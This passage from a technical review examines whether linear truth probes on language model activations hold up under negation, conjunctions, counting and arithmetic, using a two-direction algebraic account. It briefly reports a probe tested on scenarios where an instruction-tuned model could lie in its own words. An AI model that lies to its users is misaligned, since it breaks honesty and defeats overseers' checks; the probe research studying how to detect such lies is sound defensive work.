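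The last two rows have the same total because the loss is the same whichever end of the scale means "true". The researcher has to decide afterwards which end that is. If they choose the one that gives the higher accuracy, a CCS probe can never score below 50%.

Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. However, GPT-J, the only model they tested with the left-to-right design described earlier, averaged 62.1%.

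A probe can also reach a loss of exactly zero by detecting only the word "not", giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations for affirmative and negated sentences separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as removing the most prominent difference between the groups, which is their wording. CCS then relies on truth being the next most prominent difference, but that difference may be something else.

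Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with their sentences about facts and companies. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across runs.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average reading, affirmative | Average reading, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

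About half of the sentences in each group were true, so a probe that tracked truth would average roughly 0.5 on both groups. The probes at layers 60 and 56 had evidently learned to detect "not" instead. The probe at layer 52 reached a low loss in some other way that had just as little to do with truth.

It isn't entirely clear why the normalisation failed, but part of the reason may be that the probe in these results has a hidden layer of 100 units. Normalisation gives both halves the same mean activation, so a plain weighted sum has the same average in both and can't cleanly separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can still use differences in how the activations vary together, which normalisation doesn't remove. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the methods they tried, so a simpler probe might not have done better.

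Even so, these probes would pass a negation consistency test almost perfectly, since their readings for each pair add up to nearly 1.

### Marks and Tegmark's cleaner sentences

CCS did much better in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. They trained it on pairs of number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than"), and the probes classified Spanish translation sentences with over 95% accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They used linear probes and subtracted the mean from each set of activations, which makes "not" hard to exploit. Their simpler sentences may also have helped. So the failure on LLaMA 30B doesn't show that CCS always ends up detecting negation.

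They also tested supervised probes on 1,496 city sentences and the same number of negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France." *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the probes' published accuracies with those of classifiers that use only the words and letters of each sentence, without a language model. All the probes in this table are difference-of-means probes.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B | Wording only |
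|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 75% | 37% | 35% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 96% | 99% | 50% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 7% | 55% | 0% |

The wording-only scores help explain why some probes fall below chance. The "smaller than" sentences contain no "not", but swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth of a comparison as negation does. The classifier presumably learned that sentences starting with a high number tend to be true, a rule that is wrong every time once "larger" becomes "smaller". The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than the classifier. For cities, the classifier scored 35% because it had memorised some city–country pairs, and the negated set repeats every pair with the opposite label.

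Surprisingly, the larger model did much worse on negated city sentences, with 37% against the smaller model's 75%. This may be specific to that training set. In a comment under the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, one of the two *Geometry of Truth* authors reported that probes on the 70-billion-parameter model often carry over to negated sentences. The commenter also reported a correlation of −0.63 between the truth of the negated city sentences and the probability the model assigns to their text, so these probes are probably not just measuring how likely the text is.

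Probes trained on both cities and negated cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated Spanish translations, which differ from the training data in topic but share the word "not". Marks and Tegmark say that this set accounts for most of the average gain from adding negated cities. Adding them usually lowered accuracy slightly on affirmative sentences. For LLaMA-2-13B, probes trained on cities alone classified affirmative Spanish translations better than probes trained on both. Judging by accuracy alone, the extra training mostly taught the probes to handle "not".

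Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment had more encouraging results. The scores below show how far each probe's direction pushed the model's answers about false Spanish statements towards TRUE, where 1 is the full effect. None of these statements contains "not", so a better score can't come from how a probe handles that word.

| Training sentences | Probe | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
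| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Adding negated city sentences to the training data raised the effect in all four cases. One explanation is that a direction found only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with something else, such as a close association between a city and a country. In the negated sentences, that association goes with false statements instead of true ones, so training on both sets cancels some of it out. If this fully explained the increase, adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" ones should also raise the effect. But in LLaMA-2-13B, it cut the effect for difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate on the same Spanish sentences. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising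 and don't explain it.

### More capable models and later layers

Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes fail on negated sentences. They argued that the failure occurs when the model has no consistent representation of truth, and that changing the probe won't fix it. They tested eight Llama models on six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations. For each topic, they trained four types of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions.

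| Model | Topics on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The newer 8-billion-parameter model matched the older 13-billion-parameter one, so size isn't the only factor. The type of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe.

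But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe would pass if it ranked the true sentence higher in only 51 of 100 true–false pairs. As a control, they trained the same four types of probe on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, which contains no information about animals. Two of the four still exceeded 0.5 on held-out affirmative sentences (the AUROCs were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58). The table is therefore better evidence that, in stronger models, negation stops inverting the readings than that the probes become reliable.

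The results also don't settle the dispute with Levinstein and Herrmann, because the eight models don't include LLaMA 30B, the model they tested. Marks and Tegmark's 37% came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so using a large model doesn't guarantee that readings reverse under negation.

Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, Spanish translations were the only statements that showed more than a little separation at any layer, so on most topics there may have been no clear truth direction to carry over.

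Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on ordinary city sentences classified other city sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated city sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means that in nearly every pair of one true and one false sentence, it scored the false one higher. From the middle layers onwards, it ranked negated sentences well. Whether readings seem to reverse correctly under negation therefore depends on the layer tested. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for this size of model, just after the layers where the ranking was inverted, so they might have got better results from later layers.

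Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the line from false to true city sentences pointed the opposite way from the same line for negated city sentences. In later layers the two lines were at right angles, and later still they lined up. They suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, and that later layers compute a more abstract feature that fits both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues describe the change using two directions, one that flips with negation and one that doesn't.

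Nearly all of this evidence comes from transfer tests, which are easier to pass than the rule that a statement and its negation should have readings that add up to 1. Consider these invented readings:

| Statement | True? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | 0.9 |
| The city of Paris is in Germany. | no | 0.2 |
| The city of Paris is not in Germany. | yes | 0.4 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | 0.1 |

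AUROC is 1.0 within the affirmative sentences and within the negated ones. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels both "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is not in Germany" false, and their readings add up to only 0.6. Here "not" lowers the readings in general, which AUROC within each group can't detect. Marks and Tegmark's accuracies can't detect it either, because subtracting each set's mean removes any such shift before the activations reach the probe.

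*Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, reports a truth direction for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones. The method for finding that direction accounts for whether each training statement is negated, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained only on affirmative statements would do as well.

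*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about geography in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, before any training to follow instructions. The models' own answers were less accurate. The gap between their answers to true and false statements was 0.80 standard deviations for OLMo 2, a weak separation, and −0.88 for Apertus, which tended to favour the false statements. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged these statements perfectly. Apertus's activations therefore contained the correct answers, but if a belief has to be something the model uses, the probe's perfect score isn't enough to show that Apertus believed them.

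## Why does negation invert some probes, and what repairs them?

A probe that scores below chance on negated sentences must be detecting a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) identified what that feature could be. They found that in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, true and false affirmative sentences separate along one direction, and true and false negated sentences along another. They explained both separations with the same two underlying directions.

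### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues model the activation h of a sentence as a sum:

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the sentence's topic. The variable τ is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The variable p is 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-dependent one. The longer either vector is, the more it moves the activation.

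The t_G term tracks whether the whole sentence is true, so it has the same sign for every true sentence, with or without "not". The coefficient of t_P, τ·p, is 1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" taken out. It is 1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", where τ and p are both −1, so t_P tracks whether Paris and France go together. The "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark suspected in early layers is a looser version of t_P.

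Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe on affirmative sentences only. Since p is 1 throughout, the true sentences average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P. Subtracting gives

w = 2(t_G + t_P).

For negated sentences, p is −1, so the true average minus the false average is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated sentences therefore exceeds its average for false ones by

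w·2(t_G − t_P) = 4(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between the two directions. The probe ranks negated sentences correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, and backwards if t_P is longer. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones. On affirmative sentences the same calculation gives 4|t_G + t_P|², which can't be negative, so testing on more affirmative sentences will never reveal the problem.

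The table shows the scores (t_G + t_P)·(h − μ) for three invented pairs of lengths, with t_G and t_P at right angles.

| Sentence | True? | t_G = 2, t_P = 1 | t_G = 1, t_P = 1 | t_G = 1, t_P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Germany. | no | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Germany. | yes | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | −3 | 0 | 3 |

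The probes in the first and last of these cases score identically on affirmative sentences, although one handles "not" correctly and the other gets every negated sentence wrong.

### Training on both polarities

The obvious remedy is to train on negated sentences too. If half the training sentences are negated, and half of each kind are true, t_P has a plus sign in half of the true sentences and a minus sign in the other half. It therefore cancels when the true sentences are averaged, and the difference of means is 2t_G.

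A few negated sentences aren't enough. If a share q of the training sentences is affirmative, the direction becomes

w = 2(t_G + (2q − 1)t_P).

When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to their training data, these made up less than a tenth of the total. At that proportion, the formula removes only about a sixth of t_P, which may be why the extra sentences helped so little. (Their probes were non-linear, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

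Bürger and colleagues call their own classifier TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set it out as follows:

1. Collect activations for true and false sentences of both polarities, label each for truth and for polarity, and subtract the overall mean.
2. Find the truth direction by least squares, meaning the weights whose sum comes closest to 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones.
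3. Find a polarity direction by logistic regression, using the labels "affirmative" and "negated" and ignoring truth.
4. Project each activation onto both directions, which leaves two numbers per sentence.
5. Take a weighted sum of the two numbers, add a constant and apply the sigmoid to get the reading.

The polarity direction in this procedure separates sentences with "not" from sentences without it, whether or not they are true. It is a different direction from t_P. It lets the classifier use a different cut-off for each group, which helps if "not" raises or lowers all the truth scores together. But the last step combines the scores only by addition, so the polarity score can't flip an inverted truth score back.

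A weighted sum of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the finished classifier, despite its two directions, is an ordinary linear probe with an unusual training procedure. Training on both affirmative and negated statements repairs the inversion, because it lets the fit find a direction that works for both.

A summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety research, reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. The harder test used 52 realistic scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct could lie in its own words after some context.

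| Classifier | Accuracy on the lie scenarios |
|---|---|
| TTPD | 95 ± 2% |
| Logistic regression | 79 ± 8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 73 ± 12% |

The conference slides by Bürger and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 93.8 ± 1.5%. These are good results for a probe trained on short textbook sentences. But the scenarios test how widely the probe generalises, and a better-fitted probe could do well on them even if the two-direction account of negation were wrong.

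The account also sorts all sentences into two polarities. "Paris lacks a coastline" has a negative meaning but contains no "not", so it isn't obvious which value of p it should have. Bürger lists as an open problem how to tell from the activations whether a model treats a sentence as affirmative, negated or neither.

### A check on a small model

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the account more directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false versions of each fact, both affirmative and negated. An axis found from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Adding the affirmative and negated truth directions cancels t_P, and the resulting estimate of t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

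The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The affirmative direction is t_G + t_P and the negated one is t_G − t_P, so their cosine has the same sign as |t_G|² − |t_P|². Since it is negative, t_P is longer than t_G, by a factor of about 1.6 if the two are at right angles. The formula then predicts an inversion, which is what Vicidomini found.

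It predicts the size of the inversion less accurately. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread for both polarities, and the two truth directions are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 would give an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated facts. The actual AUROC of 0.079 is much closer to perfect inversion, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

### How the balance changes across layers

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative sentences gives inverted truth readings for negated sentences in layers 4 to 10 but recovers in the middle layers. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related activation variance that t_G and t_P each explain.

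| Layer | Share explained by t_G | Share explained by t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than t_P's | falling |

Variance grows with the square of length, so we can put these shares into the formula in place of |t_G|² and |t_P|². If the directions are at right angles, the separation on negated sentences, as a fraction of the separation on affirmative ones, is

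(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

At layer 7, the fraction is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or −0.58, so the probe should rank negated sentences backwards, with a little over half its usual separation. At layer 12 the fraction is 0, so the probe shouldn't be able to rank them at all. This crossover falls between layer 10, the last inverted layer, and the later layers where t_G dominates and the ranking is correct.

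A fraction of −0.58 can go with an AUROC close to 0 because AUROC depends on how far apart the two averages are compared with the spread around them. If the affirmative averages are six standard deviations apart, for example, the negated ones are 3.5 standard deviations apart in the wrong order, and with bell-shaped scores the AUROC is about 0.01.

This illustrates the formula more than it tests it, because the shares are approximate and Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, which may not find the same direction as difference of means. Still, the formula predicts the order of events correctly. It also suggests that, at layer 7's proportions, negated sentences would have to make up more than about 37% of the training set before a difference-of-means probe ranked negations correctly.

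The early-layer probe results fit t_P as defined above, which tracks whether the city and country belong together and ignores the "not". Poulis and colleagues say that these probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which is misleading. A probe that detected only polarity would give every affirmative sentence the same score, so its AUROC on affirmative sentences would be 0.5, but these probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences held out from training. Memorised city–country pairs wouldn't explain that result either.

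### Is the two-direction picture only a passing stage?

Bürger and colleagues, whose models included the earlier LLaMA3-8B, ran their analysis at layer 12. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions are about equally strong at that layer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

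They are right that the balance doesn't last, and its changes also account for the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. The affirmative and negated truth directions should be opposed when t_P is much longer than t_G, at right angles when the lengths are equal, and aligned when t_G is much longer. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found something similar when they added context to a statement instead of "not". The truth directions with and without the context were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

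This change is still consistent with the two-direction model, which Poulis and colleagues use to measure it. If the lengths of t_G and t_P can vary by layer, the model describes both the early inversion and the later recovery. Their proportions at one layer therefore can't be assumed to hold at every other layer.

The timing of the change also seems to differ between models. Poulis and colleagues report the shares only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where t_G had the larger share by layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P was still longer at layer 14 of 28. Vicidomini found the same at layer 15 by taking the difference between the true and false member of each pair, mixing affirmative and negated pairs, and finding the strongest direction in the differences. Under the two-direction model, this direction should be the longer of t_G and t_P. It was almost parallel to t_P (a cosine of 0.959) and nearly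 at right angles to t_G (0.157).

Vicidomini chose layer 14 because the probe classified affirmative sentences well there. Choosing a layer this way is common, but here it led to a layer where the probe classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

It is also unclear whether the representation of truth stays stable after the transition. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple factual statements point in similar directions across the late layers, which suggests a stable truth direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, truth became harder to read soon after its peak. On affirmative statements, the AUROC of Vicidomini's axis fell from 0.793 to 0.712 within three layers, even when a new axis was fitted at the later layer.

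A model can still answer incorrectly after the probe's readings become correct again. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models often answer questions with negation incorrectly, even though they contain components that process it correctly. The errors come from late-layer attention modules that produce simple shortcuts, and disabling these modules greatly improved accuracy.

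### Could t_G break on something other than negation?

TTPD removes the influence of one variable, polarity, because its training data include both affirmative and negated statements. In a comment on the forum summary, Kretschmar asked whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of features that happens to work on the sentences tested so far. One suggested component was a feature that combines truth with whether the text is French.

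The earlier algebra shows why this would matter. Let f be 1 for English and −1 for French, and add a term τ·f·t_F to the activation. In an all-English training set f is always 1, so the "general" direction any of these methods finds is t_G + t_F. On French sentences, the separation along that direction is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_F|². This is the same problem that negation causes, and adding negated English sentences to the training set would not fix it, however many were added.

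Bürger replied that the research couldn't rule this out. The evidence against it was that t_G still worked reasonably well on unseen topics, new types of statement, the lie scenarios and sentences with different final punctuation. Bürger agreed that it would take tests on many more kinds of change to be confident that t_G is elementary, "if something like that even exists". The existing tests provide some evidence, since each could have exposed a hidden component. But good results on new topics provide little evidence about a variable that stays fixed throughout, such as language in an all-English test.

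The concern comes from a LessWrong post by Samuel Marks, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. t_P corresponds to the XOR of truth and negation, up to a change of sign. Marks found that probes could read many such combinations from a model's activations, including ones with no apparent use. If models represent such combinations for arbitrary features, finding a reliable truth direction requires training data that vary in every feature the model represents linearly, and nobody could build that dataset.

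A commenter on the post objected that probes would fail far more often than they do if these combinations were as strong as the features they combine. By the formula, if t_F is a third as long as t_G and at right angles to it, French sentences keep 80% of the separation that English ones have. The probe would fail on French only if t_F were nearly as long as t_G.

There is some reason to expect most such terms to be short, because a combination can arise by accident when a model computes one feature slightly differently in the presence of another. In a similar experiment on another model, a commenter could classify two unrelated features with over 90% accuracy (whether a text began with "Alice" or "Bob", and whether a product review was positive), but their XOR with at most 75%. These preliminary results suggest that the XOR has a weaker signal.

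Negation may be unusual in this respect. A model has to combine the claim with the presence of "not" to work out whether a negated sentence is true, so it has a use for a strong t_P. Translating a sentence into French doesn't change its truth, so the model has no comparable use for t_F. This is a plausible reason to worry less about other variables, but they still need to be tested.

The choice between a basic feature and a mixture may also be too simple. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models contain truth directions at several levels of generality, from one that covers every domain to others that are specific to a single domain. If so, a probe trained on a narrow set of sentences could find a blend of general and specific directions, even though a fully general one exists.

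### How many directions does truth need?

Two directions are enough to describe simple sentences with and without "not". Vicidomini argues that the number isn't fixed and depends on what the model knows and on how varied the sentences are. The evidence is the gap between a single axis, found from the differences within true–false pairs, and a logistic regression probe on the same activations. These are the results for affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

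| Sentences | AUROC, single axis | AUROC, logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The effect of knowledge looks weak. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts, yet the gap was barely larger than for common facts. Vicidomini also says that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge increases, but the figures for individual models don't support this. The larger of two Granite models completed more facts correctly and had a slightly larger gap (0.150 against 0.144). Two Gemma models had similar scores on the facts, but the one that completed slightly fewer correctly had a gap of 0.007, against 0.098 for the other.

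The mixed set is stronger evidence for variety, since its gap is more than three times as large. But even that gap doesn't show how many dimensions are involved. A logistic regression probe is also a single weighted sum, so it too uses only one direction, and it reached 0.841 on the mixed set. Its direction may just be better chosen, tilted away from irrelevant variation as Marks and Tegmark described.

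The measured gap also depends on whether the statement ends with a full stop. Vicidomini put one after every statement so that both members of a pair had the same last token. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes the almost one-dimensional appearance of truth in this case to the identity of the answer word, not to the model's judgement of the sentence.

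The direct evidence for a second dimension still comes from negation. On the common affirmative facts, adding a second direction to Vicidomini's axis gave an AUROC of 0.931, slightly below the 0.938 of the axis alone, so testing only those sentences would not have revealed t_P.

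## Do readings hold for conjunctions and for claims that take several steps to check?

Probes trained on simple statements usually rank conjunctions well and disjunctions somewhat less well. They do much worse on claims that take counting or more than one step of arithmetic to check. The conjunction results are weaker evidence than they look, because a probe can rank conjunctions correctly without combining the two claims.

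### Transfer to "and" and "or"

Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city sentences into 1,500 conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …") and 1,500 disjunctions ("It is the case either that … or that …"). To make about half the conjunctions true, they made each sentence in a pair true independently with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. A probability of 0.5 would have made only a quarter of the conjunctions true. For disjunctions they used a probability of 0.29, which also makes about half of them true.

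Probes trained on simple sentences generally did well across the test sets in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. True and false conjunctions separated in later layers than true and false simple sentences, as we'd expect if the model has to compute whether each half is true before it can compute whether the whole is.

Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction that held up reasonably well on new types of statement. They made conjunctions and disjunctions for all six of their topics. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses similar sentences, with 500 per set. One of its false conjunctions is that humans need oxygen to breathe and the sun revolves around the moon.

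In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on simple affirmative and negated statements about all six topics, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative ones. The training topics covered the facts in the test sentences, so mainly the logical form was new. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above the chance AUROC of 0.5 on every topic, for both "and" and "or". Scores were clearly lower for "or" on three topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words), and Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. Probes tended to score higher on more capable Llama models.

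### Passing without combining the claims

If a researcher makes every false conjunction by changing the second half, as in the oxygen example, a probe that reads only the second half will classify every conjunction correctly. This is a realistic worry because probes usually read the last token, which comes straight after the second half.

Marks and Tegmark's design limits this shortcut but doesn't remove it. In their false conjunctions, the second half is false about 59% of the time. A probe that reads only the second half ranks that 59% below every true conjunction and ties the other 41% with the true ones. A tie counts as half a win, so the probe's AUROC is 0.59 + 0.41/2, or about 0.79.

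The table gives the same calculation for some other features a probe might detect, assuming the probe detects each feature perfectly.

| What the probe detects | AUROC on conjunctions | AUROC on disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the second half is true | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Whether either half is false | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Whether either half is true | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| How many halves are true | 1.00 | 1.00 |

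Every number here is above 0.5, so any of these kinds of probe would count as a success by Bao and colleagues' standard. The second row also suggests another explanation for their weaker results on "or". A probe that mainly responds to a falsehood somewhere in the sentence will do well on conjunctions, since a true conjunction contains none. It will do badly on disjunctions, even if the model understands "or" perfectly well, because most true disjunctions contain a false half.

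The last row is more troubling because a probe that only counts true halves, ignoring the words "both" and "either", has a perfect AUROC on both sets. Its accuracy is also perfect if the researcher subtracts each set's mean activation, as Marks and Tegmark do. The conjunctions contain 1.41 true halves on average, so only those with two true halves score above the mean. The disjunctions average 0.59, so one true half is enough.

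A researcher could detect a counting probe by taking one true and one false claim, such as "Paris is in France" and "Baghdad is in China", and comparing the readings for "both" and "either" without centring the two sets separately. The "both" compound is false and the "either" compound is true, but the counting probe gives them the same reading.

One published result counts against the one-half shortcut. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step arithmetic and tested it on simple city sentences, negated ones and Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions. Its average AUROC across these tasks was 0.96. Even if it scored 1.0 on the other two, it must have scored at least about 0.87 on conjunctions, more than the 0.79 a probe could get by reading only one half. The probe could still be detecting falsehoods or counting true halves.

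### Obeying the probability bounds

These tests all measure whether a probe scores true compounds above false ones. If readings are degrees of belief, the reading for "A and B" must also lie within bounds set by the readings for A and B. In particular, it can't exceed the lower of the two. A probe can classify every conjunction correctly and still break this rule. In the invented example below, the probe gives each conjunction the average of its readings for the two halves.

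| Statement | True? | Reading | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | 0.85 | |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | yes | 0.75 | |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | no | 0.05 | |
| Both Paris is in France and Toronto is in Canada. | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Both Paris is in France and Baghdad is in China. | no | 0.45 | 0 to 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all five statements correctly. But its reading for "Paris is in France and Baghdad is in China" is nine times its reading for "Baghdad is in China" alone. If these readings were degrees of belief, the model would be far more confident that both claims are true than that the second one is. A probe that averages its readings for A and B will break the upper bound whenever the two differ, because their average is then higher than the lower one. Checking the bounds can therefore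 reveal a shortcut that checking against true/false labels misses.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these bounds, which would use one probe to read A, B and "A and B". The closest work, by Dies and colleagues, uses sentences of the form "Given x, P". The logic of these sentences sets four limits on the readings for x, P and the conditional. One is that the conditional's reading for "true" can't exceed P's. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four limits exactly. But even a breach of 0.001 counts as a failure, and the typical adjustment needed to restore coherence was small.

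The readings for conditionals came from a separate probe, so the study only shows that the outputs of two probes are roughly consistent with each other. It doesn't show that a probe trained on simple statements gives coherent readings for compound ones. Dies and colleagues also trained a probe on sentences of the form "x and P", and found that its probability estimates changed when they swapped the halves. Swapping the halves doesn't change the meaning, so a reading of belief should stay the same.

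Researchers have run such checks on the probabilities that models give as answers. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) asked four models for the probabilities of pairs of events and of their combinations, then checked identities that coherent answers must satisfy. For example, the probabilities of A and of B should add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and of "A or B". The answers were not coherent. *Beyond Calibration* found a related fault in Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly. When exactly one of three options had to be true, Jev's probabilities for the separate statements exceeded the correct total by 0.14. These are faults in the models' outputs, and a probe on the same models might do better or worse.

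Probes can also be trained for coherence. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) treats the consistency loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a measure of incoherence and proposes replacing it with more general measures. This might produce better probes, but we would then learn as little from testing their coherence as we do from testing CCS probes on negation.

### Counting and calculation

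Checking a conjunction takes two facts and one simple operation. Poulis and colleagues also tested tasks that need progressively more steps, using only well-known cities so that harder tasks wouldn't require rarer knowledge. These are the tasks, each with the share of the variation in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that lies along its own truth direction.

| Task | Example or description | Share of variation |
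|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| Negation | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Conjunction | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 1.1% |
| Counting, six cities | The same, with counts for two countries at once | 1.1% |
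| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The shares measure how prominent truth is, not how well a probe can read it. For one-step arithmetic, the share is only 1.0%, but true and false sums still separate well.

At this layer, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to negations and conjunctions, but not to counting tasks with five or six cities. The paper is inconsistent about the two-city version. The main text treats it as an exception to the poor transfer, because a claim that both cities are in France is a conjunction, but the appendix groups it with the tasks where transfer was poor.

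Training on counting didn't fix the problem. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82.

The five-city probe scored 0.82 using the same token and layer as the two-city probe, so information about whether the count was right was present there, and a weighted sum could extract it. The two-city probe scored 0.57 because it measured along a different direction and missed most of that information. Its score was 0.07 above guessing, about a fifth of the five-city probe's margin of 0.32. If both probes had scored 0.57, the natural explanation would have been that the model hadn't worked out the answer and so had no belief to detect.

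This is a problem for the idea of a single truth direction, and for the standard of uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for belief. It isn't clear, though, that the five-city probe detects whether the claim is true. It might detect only a rough mismatch, such as a sentence that says four cities are in Germany when only one is, and miss counts that are off by one. The model would then represent information related to the claim's truth without representing whether the claim is true. Comparing the probe's errors on counts that are off by one with its errors on counts that are far off would help to distinguish these possibilities. It would also help to know whether the model can answer these questions when asked, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse its answers.

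Arithmetic shows a similar decline. The probe trained on one-step arithmetic, which did very well on city sentences, did noticeably worse on two-step arithmetic and worse still on three-step. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step. For these tasks, the number of steps seems to have mattered more than the subject, since the one-step probe transferred better to cities than to slightly longer sums.

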